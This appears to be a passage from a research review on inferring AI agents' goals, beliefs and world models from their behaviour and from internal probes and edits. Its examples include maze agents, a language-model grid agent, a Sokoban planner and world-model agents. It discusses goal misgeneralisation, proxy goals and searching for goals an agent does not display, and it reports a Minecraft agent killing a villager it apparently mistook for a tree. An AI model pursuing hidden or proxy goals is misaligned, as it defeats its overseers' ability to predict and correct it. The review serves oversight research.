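| It picks the best available action | It likes cheese |
| It picks the worst available action | It dislikes cheese |
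| It follows a fixed rule that leads to cheese | Anything |

More mazes can't distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same choice in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A true account of a person's values and all the biases in their decisions is enough to compute their policy, so a description of the policy need not be much longer than that account. The false explanation that the person follows this policy and values nothing is therefore about as simple as the true one.

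The agency test in Kenton and colleagues' work has the same limitation. A mouse that dislikes cheese and always picks the worst action would adapt whenever the cheese moved, and would stop adapting if the experimenter carried the mouse to one side. The test would correctly show that the cheese matters to this mouse, but the experimenter could conclude that the mouse likes cheese only by assuming that agents choose the best policy.

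For a trained agent, the strangest explanations are easy to dismiss. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn reward, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that competently seeks whatever it values least. But that argument relies on knowing how the agent was trained, not just on its behavior. More ordinary explanations can be hard to tell apart. An agent that takes one pellet now instead of three in a minute may care little about the future, or it may be unable to plan a minute ahead. Someone who wanted to help the agent get what it values would need to know which.

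### What a goal-directedness score leaves open

MacDermott and colleagues' score compares predictions of an agent's choices based on a goal with random guessing. It handles irrationality by assuming that it takes a particular form. For each level of success at the goal, they use the most random policy that achieves that level, hence the name maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice, this policy picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's value and $\beta$ is the agent's competence. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has $\beta = \log 4$, or about 1.39.

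A high score doesn't determine the agent's reward function. Suppose a mouse can choose between cheese, water and an empty room, and always takes the cheese. If $\beta$ is large enough, a goal that values them at 1, 0.9 and 0 predicts this perfectly, and so does one that values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Both get the maximum score of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If a lamp always stands beside the cheese, a goal of reaching the lamp gets this score too. The experimenter still needs the gambles that reveal the value of water and the mazes that separate the cheese from the lamp.

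A low score doesn't rule out a goal either, because the agent may have false beliefs. For example, a mouse may want cheese but be convinced that the cheese is always on the right, when it is on the left half the time. The mouse always goes right, so the location of the cheese doesn't help predict its choice, and its score for cheese is zero.

### Finding beliefs where a policy switches

If we know what an agent values, its choices can reveal what it believes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a strong version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They assume that we know the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which its utility depends. If we also know the agent's best policy under a sufficiently rich set of interventions, we can recover the causal model of everything upstream of the utility, including the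 arrows and the probabilities. This works even for variables the agent never observes.

The required set is very large. It contains every intervention that fixes or remaps the values of environment variables regardless of other variables, such as moving an object two tiles to the right. It also contains every random mixture of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies and chooses accordingly.

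The method works because of the mixtures. For example, a simulated hiker has to choose between boots and shoes before seeing the weather or the path. The hiker gets a utility of 1 for wearing boots on a muddy path or shoes on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The experimenter sees only the footwear and wants to know how rain affects mud.

If the experimenter makes it rain, the hiker chooses boots. This shows that mud is more likely than not after rain. To find out how likely, the experimenter makes it rain with probability $m$, dries the path otherwise, and tells the hiker $m$. If rain causes mud with probability $x$, the overall chance of mud is $mx$, and the hiker should switch from shoes to boots when $mx = 1/2$. If the hiker switches at $m = 0.625$, then $x = 0.8$.

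If the hiker would normally choose shoes, the experimenter mixes in a soaked path instead of a dry one. The hiker then switches when $mx + (1-m) = 1/2$.

| What happens with probability $m$ | What happens otherwise | Switch at $m$ | Inferred chance of mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter makes it rain | Dry path | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Experimenter prevents rain | Soaked path | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| Nothing changes | Soaked path | 0.725 | 0.31 |

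Since forcing or preventing rain changes the chance of mud, there is a causal path from rain to mud. We can also use the last row to work out how often it rains. If it rains with probability $\rho$, then $0.8\rho + 0.1(1 - \rho) = 0.31$, so $\rho = 0.3$. We have recovered a small causal model of the weather from someone's choices of footwear.

Richens and Everitt find the switching point by drawing many random values of the mixing probability and counting how often the agent picks each option. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. The agent can be imperfect. When its regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy) is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, although the method may miss weak causal links.

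The theorem holds for almost all environments, but not all. Suppose $Y$ is a random payoff with an average of zero, $X$ changes only how widely $Y$ varies, and the agent cares only about its average payoff. No choice depends on $X$, so the agent's behavior reveals nothing about $X$.

The requirement that decisions not affect the environment is more restrictive. An image classifier meets it, but most agents that move around do not. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) reports extending the theorem with Karthika Mohan to tasks in which decisions do affect the environment, such as when a controller turns on a sprinkler and changes how damp the lawn is.

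A bigger limitation is that the theorem applies only to agents that do well under all these interventions. Many of the trained agents in the maze experiments failed after a single object moved, so the theorem doesn't show that they had learned a causal model, though they may still have learned something about causes.

### Extracting a world model from goals

An experimenter can also change the agent's goal instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at achieving the many-step goals it is given, its policy contains an accurate model of what its actions do. They also give an algorithm that extracts this model from the policy alone.

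Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button in room A takes a robot to room B. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and it has to commit to one with its first action:

- Turn left, then press the button $n$ times in room A and reach room B at most $k$ times.
- Turn right, then press the button $n$ times in room A and reach room B more than $k$ times.

Between presses, the robot walks back to room A. A competent robot picks whichever option is more likely to succeed. The experimenter starts with a low $k$, for which the robot turns right, and raises it until the robot turns left. If this first happens at $k^*$, the estimated probability is $(k^* - 1/2)/n$. The experimenter needs only the robot's first action under each goal, so the robot never has to press the button.

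If the true probability is 0.7 and $n = 10$, the chance of reaching room B at most six times is 0.35, and the chance of reaching it at most seven times is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore switches at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 presses, it switches at $k = 70$, and the estimate is 0.695.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate $\delta$. The agent has to achieve each goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. If this holds for goals with up to $N$ steps, and $P$ is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

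$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(N-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with 100 presses counts as 201 steps. For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.048. With $\delta = 0.9$ the bound rises to 0.145, but goals nine times as long would bring it back to 0.048. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it does much better than chance on very long goals. The bound is less useful for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, the same 201 steps and $\delta = 0.1$ allow an error of 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

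Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and then compared the extracted models with the true probabilities. The table gives the average error.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
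| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals barely helped with the agents that had little experience, presumably because those agents had poor models. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked well when their average performance was good.

The agents in this experiment planned their actions with an explicit world model that they had learned. The algorithm didn't have access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether choices can reveal one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that a capable agent without an explicit model must have an implicit one. Our only support for that claim is the theorem, which covers only fully observable environments. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, and the agent may not use that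 information to plan.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. To reach room B immediately, an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Choosing the red button is optimal if red and blue both lead to room B with probability 0.2, and also if both do so with probability 0.9. Richens and colleagues use this idea to prove that an optimal short-sighted agent's policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability. Long goals avoid the problem because they make the agent compare a probability with a number the experimenter chooses.

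Adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must be able to predict what follows each action, but if two features of the next state always change together, it doesn't need to know whether one causes the other. An agent that has to cope with interventions on those features does need to know.

### When beliefs and preferences are both unknown

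Inverse reinforcement learning finds an agent's goal from its policy but requires a known environment, while the algorithm of Richens and colleagues finds a model of the environment from the policy but requires known goals. If the agent may have both unfamiliar values and false beliefs, very different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

The mouse from the agency test can illustrate this if we take away the ice, so that it always reaches the side it chooses. It believes that the cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and otherwise on the left. It values cheese on the right $k$ times as much as cheese on the left, perhaps because the right side is warmer. The experimenter announces that if the cheese is on the right, it will move to the left with probability $r$. The mouse now believes that the cheese will be on the right with probability $(1-r)q$, so going right is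 worth $k(1-r)q$ and going left is worth $1 - (1-r)q$. It switches from right to left when these are equal, which gives

$$(1-r)\,q = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Suppose the mouse switches at $r = 0.444$. Any pair of values with $q(1+k) = 1.8$ fits:

| Belief $q$ that the cheese is on the right | Relative value $k$ of cheese on the right |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.36 | 4 |

The mouse in the second row likes both sides equally and is confident that the cheese is on the right. The mouse in the last row thinks the cheese is probably on the left but goes right because it values cheese there much more. Measuring the switching point more precisely doesn't tell the four mice apart, since they all make the same choice at every value of $r$.

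The experimenter can separate $k$ from $q$ with a second experiment, in which the mouse's earlier belief no longer matters. In each round, the cheese goes on the right with a probability $z$ that the experimenter sets and the mouse knows. The mouse should switch from left to right at $z = 1/(1+k)$. With $z = 0.4$, a mouse with $k = 1$ goes left, because it switches at 0.5, and a mouse with $k = 2$ goes right, because it switches at 0.333. Once the experimenter knows $k$, they can work out $q$ from the first experiment.

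This only works if the mouse believes the announced probability. Suppose a mouse with $q = 0.9$ and $k = 1$ gives equal weight to the announcement and to its old belief. It will keep going right until $z$ falls to 0.1, where the average of $z$ and 0.9 is one half. An experimenter who assumed that the mouse fully trusted the announcement would conclude that $k = 9$. Letting the mouse play many rounds at each value of $z$ would give its beliefs time to adjust, but an agent that keeps learning might also change what it values.

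A well-known theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives both a utility function and a unique set of beliefs from a rational agent's preferences. It doesn't remove the trade-off, because Savage assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world. In this example, that means assuming $k = 1$.

The same ambiguity affects goal misgeneralisation. An agent that runs past a coin to the end of a level may value reaching the end, or it may value the reward that the coin used to bring and wrongly expect to find it at the end. Agents of these two kinds could behave identically in many levels, but they would probably respond differently to evidence about where the reward is.

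If the experimenter knows the agent's goals but not whether its beliefs are true, the algorithm that extracts a world model can still recover what the agent believes, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that this works if we assume the agent acts consistently with its own model of the world, instead of assuming that it succeeds in the real one.

### What past behavior predicts about a new environment

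Often we can't run more experiments and have only records of an agent's behavior in the environment where it trained. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what we can predict from such records. They assume that the agent maximizes a utility we can observe and that it is grounded, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

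In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at this level. In training, these were the shares of all patients who had that blood pressure and also recovered:

| Treatment | Blood pressure at that level, and recovered | Possible recovery rate if everyone is at that level |
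|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because 60% of patients had a different blood pressure in training. The records don't show how these patients would respond to each treatment if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe that all of them would recover or that none would. Treatment 1 could be up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0 in the AI's model, or up to 40 points worse. We can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even though treatment 1 did better among the patients who naturally had that blood pressure.

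We can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other treatment's worst possible result. In the records, treatment 1 cured everyone with that blood pressure and treatment 0 cured half of them. If these rates stayed the same, we could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of patients naturally had that blood pressure. Prediction therefore depends largely on how often the training environment already looked like the new one.

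Records from several environments can narrow the ranges. Suppose the new patients will also follow a diet, and only 40% of the original patients had both the right blood pressure and diet. If we have also watched the AI treat people who took the drug, and 80% of them happened to follow the diet, the unknown share falls from 60% to 20%. We might then safely predict that the AI will choose a treatment that did much better among those 80%.

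Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions for the original example. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other in the AI's model. We could predict the AI's choice only if one of these numbers were above zero.

| What we assume about the AI | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about training are exact | −0.40 | −0.80 |
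| Its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a goal with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

We can therefore still partly predict what an agent with a proxy goal will do if we know how closely the proxy matched the intended goal in training. If we don't, we can learn nothing about its choice here from its past behavior. The same is true if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed but we have no idea how it interprets the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that in that case, no record of past behavior, however long, rules out any decision.

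Additional assumptions can help in the other direction. For example, if we knew that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once we account for a third variable, this would limit what the AI could reasonably believe about the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior, even in the environment where it trained. One definition of fairness requires that a person's expected outcome would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. If a treatment works for 60% of patients in one group, then according to the AI's model, belonging to another group might have lowered those patients' recovery rate by up to 60 percentage points or raised it by up to 40. Because this range always includes zero, the AI's behavior alone can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair. Nor can it show that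 the AI believes they are close to fair, because the range is always 100 points wide.

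## Agents studied from outside and from inside

Researchers have studied a few agents both by changing their environment and by looking inside their networks, so we can check whether the two methods give the same account of each agent.

### How an internal experiment works

Suppose a mouse goes to cheese at either end of a corridor, and we want to know whether its network represents the cheese's side and uses that representation to choose. The experimenter first looks for a candidate representation by recording the network's activations in many runs and training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cheese's side from the activations. A second probe that receives only the picture of the corridor provides a baseline, because a classifier might work out the side from the picture alone. A sparse autoencoder, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal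 Features* (2026) applies to robots, can also find candidates. It is a second network that learns to describe the activations as a long list of features, almost all of which are zero at any moment.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent might not use it. To test this, the experimenter changes the candidate during a run. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter records a run with the cheese on the left, starts a run with the cheese on the right, and replaces the chosen activations with the recorded ones. If the mouse now goes left, this is evidence that those activations carry information it needs for the choice. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) sets out this reasoning.

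Another method uses the probe itself. If $h$ is a list of activations and $p$ is the probe's list of weights for "left", the probe's score for "left" is $p \cdot h$. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

With $h = (1, 2)$ and $p = (3, 4)$, the score is 11. Raising the score to 30 gives $h' = (3.28, 5.04)$. The edit may have no effect if $\alpha$ is too low, and the agent may start to act at random if $\alpha$ is too high.

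The experimenter then compares the agent's actions with those in an unedited run and in a run with a control edit. The control for a push along the probe's direction can be an equally large push in a random direction, because any large disturbance might send the mouse the wrong way. The control for a patch can be a patch from another run with the cheese on the same side, which should leave the mouse's choice unchanged.

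### A maze agent with two targets

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. To study the agent from outside, Mini and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere in new mazes. They kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that block and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner.

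The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and when it was close to the fork, measured either in steps or in a straight line. So the agent's target depends partly on the layout of the maze.

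An agent that planned well would respond to the number of steps to the cheese but not to the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. Their evidence is fairly thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of the 13 similar agents they compared, a greater straight-line distance did not make the agent less likely to go for the cheese. The two distances also tend to rise and fall together in random mazes, so a better test would use many pairs of mazes that differ only in the straight-line distance.

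The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but apparently also something else.

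Patching 11 randomly chosen channels was a further control. The table gives the average change in the agent's move probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels patched | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. Mini and colleagues concede that the effect is weaker than it should be if these channels represented only the cheese's location.

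They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $t$ moves that lead straight there:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

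In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are not the share of runs in which the agent arrived. If each move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk ten steps without a detour only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with a probability of 0.695. It would reach the target more often than that, because it could still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target.

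Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. This external experiment showed that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. In other respects, the two kinds of experiment agree. The agent went to patched-in cheese close to the corner and ignored it far from the corner, much as it treats real cheese.

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. But raising an activation in one of them is a lot like showing the agent cheese that isn't there, so the edit may change what the network represents about the maze without changing the agent's goal. Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. They calculated how the activations differ between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted this difference during a run, the agent often behaved as if the maze had no cheese. If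 the difference represented how much the agent wants cheese, we might expect that adding it would make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, but it did not.

The agent's other target, the corner, is less well understood. The researchers found an edit that drew the agent there, but the reverse edit did not keep it away, and they did not identify any channels that represent the corner as a goal.

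### A language model in a grid

Later studies have applied both methods to agents that follow written instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave text maps of small mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it for one move at a time toward a goal square. Each map shows the whole maze, so the agent doesn't need to explore or remember what it has seen. The researchers varied the size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and the walls from none to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

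In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were among the best available, but this fell to 78.7% in the largest. The share also fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in those with the most walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference in 300 pairs of grids. An agent that had merely learned to favor one direction should have done worse in some of these versions.

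The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. The published results don't include how often it took that route without the key, so we can't tell exactly how much the key affected its choice.

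Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions for these grids could also explain the behavior, because they describe at length how keys work and stress that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. The experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by removing that passage from the instructions in grids without a door, or by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that the instructions describe in the same way.

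To study the model from inside, the researchers recorded activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished, then trained probes on them to predict what each square contained. A small neural network was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurry. The most likely positions they showed for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, but the walls were often wrong.

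After the model had reasoned, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. Another probe predicted several moves at once. From the activations before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because someone who knew only that agents often keep walking in the same direction would also beat it.

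An agent may take a wrong turn because its map is mistaken, so the researchers also worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's mistakes. The table shows some of the results.

| Grids | Moves that are best in the real grid | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that are best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
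| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Most walls | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were correct according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness, a conclusion that would be hard to support from behavior alone.

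Some wrong moves will fit the decoded map by luck, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually best on any map. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how many. For every grid size, the agent's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. The agent therefore seems to have more accurate information than the probe recovered, perhaps because the model can refer back to the text of the map while it reasons. When the researchers accepted a move that suited any of several likely positions, more moves fit the decoded maps than the real grid, but accepting more positions can only raise the score.

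The study mainly decoded representations and did not edit the decoded map, but an appendix reports preliminary patching experiments. The researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They copied activations from one grid to the other in three layers, one layer at a time, and the agent's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change the move, but only at the symbols of the map or just before the model's answer. In all 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged.

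We learn little about the decoded map from these edits, because copying every layer at the map's symbols is almost the same as giving the model a different map, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. A more informative test would be to move the goal in the decoded map and see whether the agent walks to the new place. The decoded map broadly matches the agent's behavior, but as Arghal and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet established that one causes the other.

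### A planner in Sokoban

Researchers have established such a link for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is a recurrent network with no built-in world model. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

The agent's behavior suggests that it plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that making it wait six steps at the start, which gives the network more time to compute, raised its success rate by 4.7%. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push. To find out why, they trained it in a version of the game where standing still was penalized less than moving. The agent then spent the same total time in these loops but stood still for more of it, which suggests that it uses the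 loops to gain time for computation.

Extra time might also help an agent that uses good rules of thumb, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did much better with the network's activations than with the picture of the puzzle. Together, the predictions form a route for the agent and for each box.

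If the experimenter makes the agent wait, the decoded plan becomes more accurate. The plan also changes when the puzzle changes, for example when walls appear or disappear during a run. Bush and colleagues compared versions of the network saved at different points in training and found that external and internal signs of planning appeared together. The network began to solve more puzzles with extra time only once the probes could reliably decode its plans.

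To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers shifted the activations for squares on the short route in the probe's direction for "never", and shifted the activation for one square toward starting the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made equally large shifts in random directions.

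| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and some worked far better than others, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the squares on the short route in any way. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked. The decoded plans also switched to the long route in the examples that Bush and colleagues show. The agent still put all the boxes on targets, so the edits seem to have changed how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself.

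Taufeeque and colleagues got weaker results with a similar network on much harder puzzles. They edited the planned direction at a single square and checked whether the agent or the box went that way. This worked for 49.3% of edits to a box's direction and 7.1% of edits to the agent's direction. The gap between these results and Bush and colleagues' is less surprising given that Bush and colleagues designed their puzzles so that both routes led to a solution, and edited several squares over many steps. An edit to one square leaves the rest of the old plan in place, and when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

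They think some edits failed because the new direction would have trapped a box. As evidence, they report that at least one of the three alternative directions worked for 82.5% of boxes. But three independent attempts with a success rate of 49.3% would work at least once 87% of the time, so this figure doesn't support their explanation. They also observed some cases where the agent would not push a box against a wall if it would later have to move the box away from the wall. These cases support the explanation more directly.

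The two teams agree that the agent has a plan and uses it, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues saw the agent drop bad routes and concluded that it evaluates plans in something like a search. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this negative result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the mechanism in a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network extends a route forward from each box and backward from each target. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

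The weights that extend the routes encode how each move changes a position, so the agent learned part of a world model although nobody built one into it. We couldn't have learned this from its success at Sokoban or its use of extra time.

### Agents with a built-in world model

Agents that learn an explicit world model, such as DreamerV2, would suit both kinds of experiment. An experimenter could move an object, record how the agent's choices change, then make the corresponding edit to the agent's latent state and compare the effects. No published study seems to have made this comparison for a Dreamer-type agent, although a recent one would be easy to overlook.

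The latent state of such an agent has two parts, a recurrent memory and a random component (*ARB4WM*, 2026). The agent uses them to choose actions, estimate future reward and predict what will happen next. *ARB4WM* tests four of these agents under adversarial disturbances and measures, among other things, how far their latent states drift. This shows how robust the agents are, but the disturbances are designed to cause errors, not to isolate what a particular part of the latent state represents.

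*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) comes closer to combining the two approaches. It maps the paths of a DreamerV2 agent through several environments and decodes pictures of the next 50 steps from the agent's predictions. The pictures show what the world model predicts, but an experimenter would still have to change a prediction to find out whether it affects where the agent goes.

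Other researchers edit latent states but judge the results by what the model predicts. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let three world models, including DreamerV3, predict a few steps without seeing the real environment. They then replaced some of each model's activations with those it would have computed from the real observation. In CoinRun, this raised one model's accuracy about the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, its accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, still above the unedited model's 61.3%. In DreamerV3, the effects of an edit lasted because they entered its recurrent memory.

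Yao and colleagues kept the actions the same in the edited and unedited runs. This makes the predictions easy to compare, but the experiment can't show whether an edit would change an agent's choices. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also tests predictions. It makes one edit to a world model's memory and checks whether the next 12 predicted steps match what a simulator would produce in the altered situation.

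Extending these experiments to choices raises a practical problem because a Dreamer-type agent updates its latent state with each new observation. If an experimenter edits the state to represent cheese on the left while the camera still shows it on the right, the next image may undo the edit before the agent has taken more than a step. The experimenter would have to repeat the edit at every step or hide the cheese from view. If the agent still went right, they would need to check that the edit had lasted before concluding that the agent doesn't use this part of its latent state.

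In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft agent that had learned from videos of people playing. They analysed which earlier images its network attends to, and also carried out interventions. In one, a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, and the agent punched him to death, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk. The attention analysis wouldn't have predicted this attack. It showed that the agent mostly uses its last four images and a few key earlier ones, which may help it stay on task.

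*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compares seven robot policies by their behavior and their internal features. Some of the policies predict future images or states as well as actions. One of these succeeded 98.0% of the time and moved objects unrelated to the task by an average of 0.011. A policy that doesn't predict the future had a similar success rate, 96.6%, but moved such objects by an average of 0.211. Prediction alone doesn't explain the difference, because another policy that learned to predict the future in training averaged 0.212. Sparse autoencoders showed the clearest signs of future-oriented features in a policy that predicts the next images before it acts. These are correlations across a few policies that also differ in other ways.

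*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits internal features while a robot policy runs. It selects features that become active around particular events in the robot's behavior, then judges each edit by what the robot does as it continues to act and receive new images. An experimenter could judge edits to a Dreamer-type agent in the same way and compare their effects with the agent's response to a real change in the scene.

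## What external and internal experiments can each establish

The statement that a mouse wants cheese combines several claims, and good evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The table lists seven of these claims, the experiments that bear on each, and the assumption behind each inference.

| Claim | Experiment on the environment | Experiment inside the network | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
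| The cheese affects the mouse's choice | Move the cheese and nothing else | None needed | Nothing else that matters to the mouse changed |
| The mouse pursues the cheese and doesn't merely react to it | Block the usual route, or move the cheese while the mouse is walking | Edit the cheese's represented location and see whether the mouse finds a way there | The mouse is able to adjust |
| It values the cheese for itself | Cut the link between the cheese and what it leads to | Edit how much the cheese is worth to the mouse, if the network holds such a quantity | The mouse can learn of the change, and the model includes every later outcome that matters |
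| It represents where the cheese is | Hide the cheese after a glimpse | Train a probe | Nothing outside the network stores the location, and the probe responds to the cheese itself |
| It uses a particular representation | None can isolate it | Edit the representation and record the choice | The edit works the way a natural change would |
| The same goal will guide it in untested environments | Test a varied sample of environments | Check that the same representation drives the choice in all of them | The untested environments don't differ in a way that matters |
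| It has a goal that it doesn't display | Search for conditions that bring the goal out | Search for dormant or unexpressed features | The search covers the right conditions or features |

We can test whether the cheese affects the mouse's choice by moving the cheese and checking whether the choice changes. We don't need to look inside the network for this, because the effect we are testing for is the change in choice. A mouse that turns toward anything yellow would also pass, so we need obstacles and interruptions to test whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese. If it reaches the cheese by a long detour it has never practised, a fixed reaction is a poor explanation.

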